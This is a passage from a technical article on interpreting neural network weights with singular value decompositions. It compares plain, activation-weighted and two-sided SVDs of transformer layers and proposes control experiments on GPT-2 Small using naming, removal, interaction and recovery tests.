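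The singular values fit this explanation. On average, 44 to 52 percent of the components accounted for 90 percent of ΔW's squared size. For a large square matrix of independent random entries, the figure is about 51 percent. Stronger weight decay would also leave smaller final weights, which the same noise would disrupt more, and accuracy was lower with stronger decay. Truncating W itself would show whether the learned weights have high rank.

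A further experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of structure across matrices. For each task, Xu found the ten directions along which that task's gradients varied most and removed them from the vector of final weights. These directions are computed from data, and each can involve many matrices at once. Removing the directions for addition reduced accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points, while the other two tasks stayed within 1 percent of their original accuracy.

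Such structure can be hard to find by decomposing one matrix alone. In an attention head, for example, the scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K, apart from any adjustment for position. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with M⁻ᵀW_K leaves the scores unchanged. But it generally changes the SVD of each matrix, with or without weighting by C, so the directions partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

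A two-sided SVD avoids this problem if B comes from the gradients. The change of coordinates turns each query gradient g into M⁻ᵀg, so L_Bᵀ becomes L_BᵀM⁻¹, and the product L_BᵀW_QL_A stays the same. The gradients thus add some information about W_K to the decomposition, but they do not show which part of W_Q works with which part of W_K.

Bushnaq and colleagues studied attention to recent tokens by measuring interactions between parts from separate decompositions. They found a query part and a key part that interact strongly over short distances in several heads of the same layer. Removing that query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts had little effect. The mechanism became visible only when the researchers combined the parts.

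### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares plain and activation-weighted singular directions on the same interpretability measures. The closest is Manvi and Tajreen's test of tiled and whole-matrix SVDs, which included random directions and single columns of W as controls. But their main measure was output energy, which the activation-weighted SVD maximises by construction, so a higher score would not be evidence that its directions are more interpretable.

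Research on sparse autoencoders provides indirect evidence that the choice of coordinates matters. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports that whitening activations before training made it about 7 percent easier to identify concepts from a few learned directions. Whitening also greatly improved two measures of how selectively researchers could remove a concept in one type of autoencoder, but changed neither measure significantly in another. Reconstruction became slightly worse in both types. Whitening makes errors in weak directions count as much as errors in strong ones, so these gains do not support ranking directions by energy. The gains may also not carry over to an SVD, whose directions must be perpendicular in the whitened space.

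A direct test would decompose the same layers of the same models with the plain, activation-weighted and two-sided SVDs, keeping the same number of components each time. GPT-2 Small would be a good choice because researchers have already traced several of its circuits. The experiment would need one sample of text for calibration, another for naming the components and a third for scoring them, with some of the scoring text from a different kind of source. It could then apply the four tests:

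- **Naming:** Someone who has seen only a component's name predicts its response to new text, including moderate responses.
- **Removal:** The experimenter replaces a component's reading with its average and measures how specific the effect is.
- **Sparse interaction:** The experimenter counts the connections between layers that the model needs to keep its loss within a fixed limit.
- **Recovery:** In toy networks with known parts, the experimenter compares those parts with each component's filter, pattern and output direction.

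Removing equal numbers of components would favour the activation-weighted SVD, because its leading components carry the most output energy. The removal test should therefore also compare groups of components that carry equal energy.

Random rotations would separate the choice of subspace from the choice of directions within it. If R is a random k × k rotation, the truncated activation-weighted SVD can also be written as

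W′ = (UₖΣₖR)(RᵀVₖᵀS⁻¹).

The rotated parts add up to the same matrix, and their readings are still uncorrelated and have equal energy. If the original components outperform the plain ones but not their own rotated versions, using the data has given a better subspace without identifying meaningful directions inside it. Outperforming the rotated versions would be evidence that the individual directions are meaningful. The plain SVD needs the same control, with RᵀVₖᵀ as the second factor.

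Principal components of the layer's output would be another control. When computed on the same data without centring, they are the same as the activation-weighted SVD's output directions. Any advantage of those directions over plain SVD directions would therefore also be an advantage of ordinary principal component analysis, and would not show that decomposing the weights had helped. Computing the components from a second calibration sample would show how much the scores depend on the sample, and centring the outputs first would show how much they depend on the mean.
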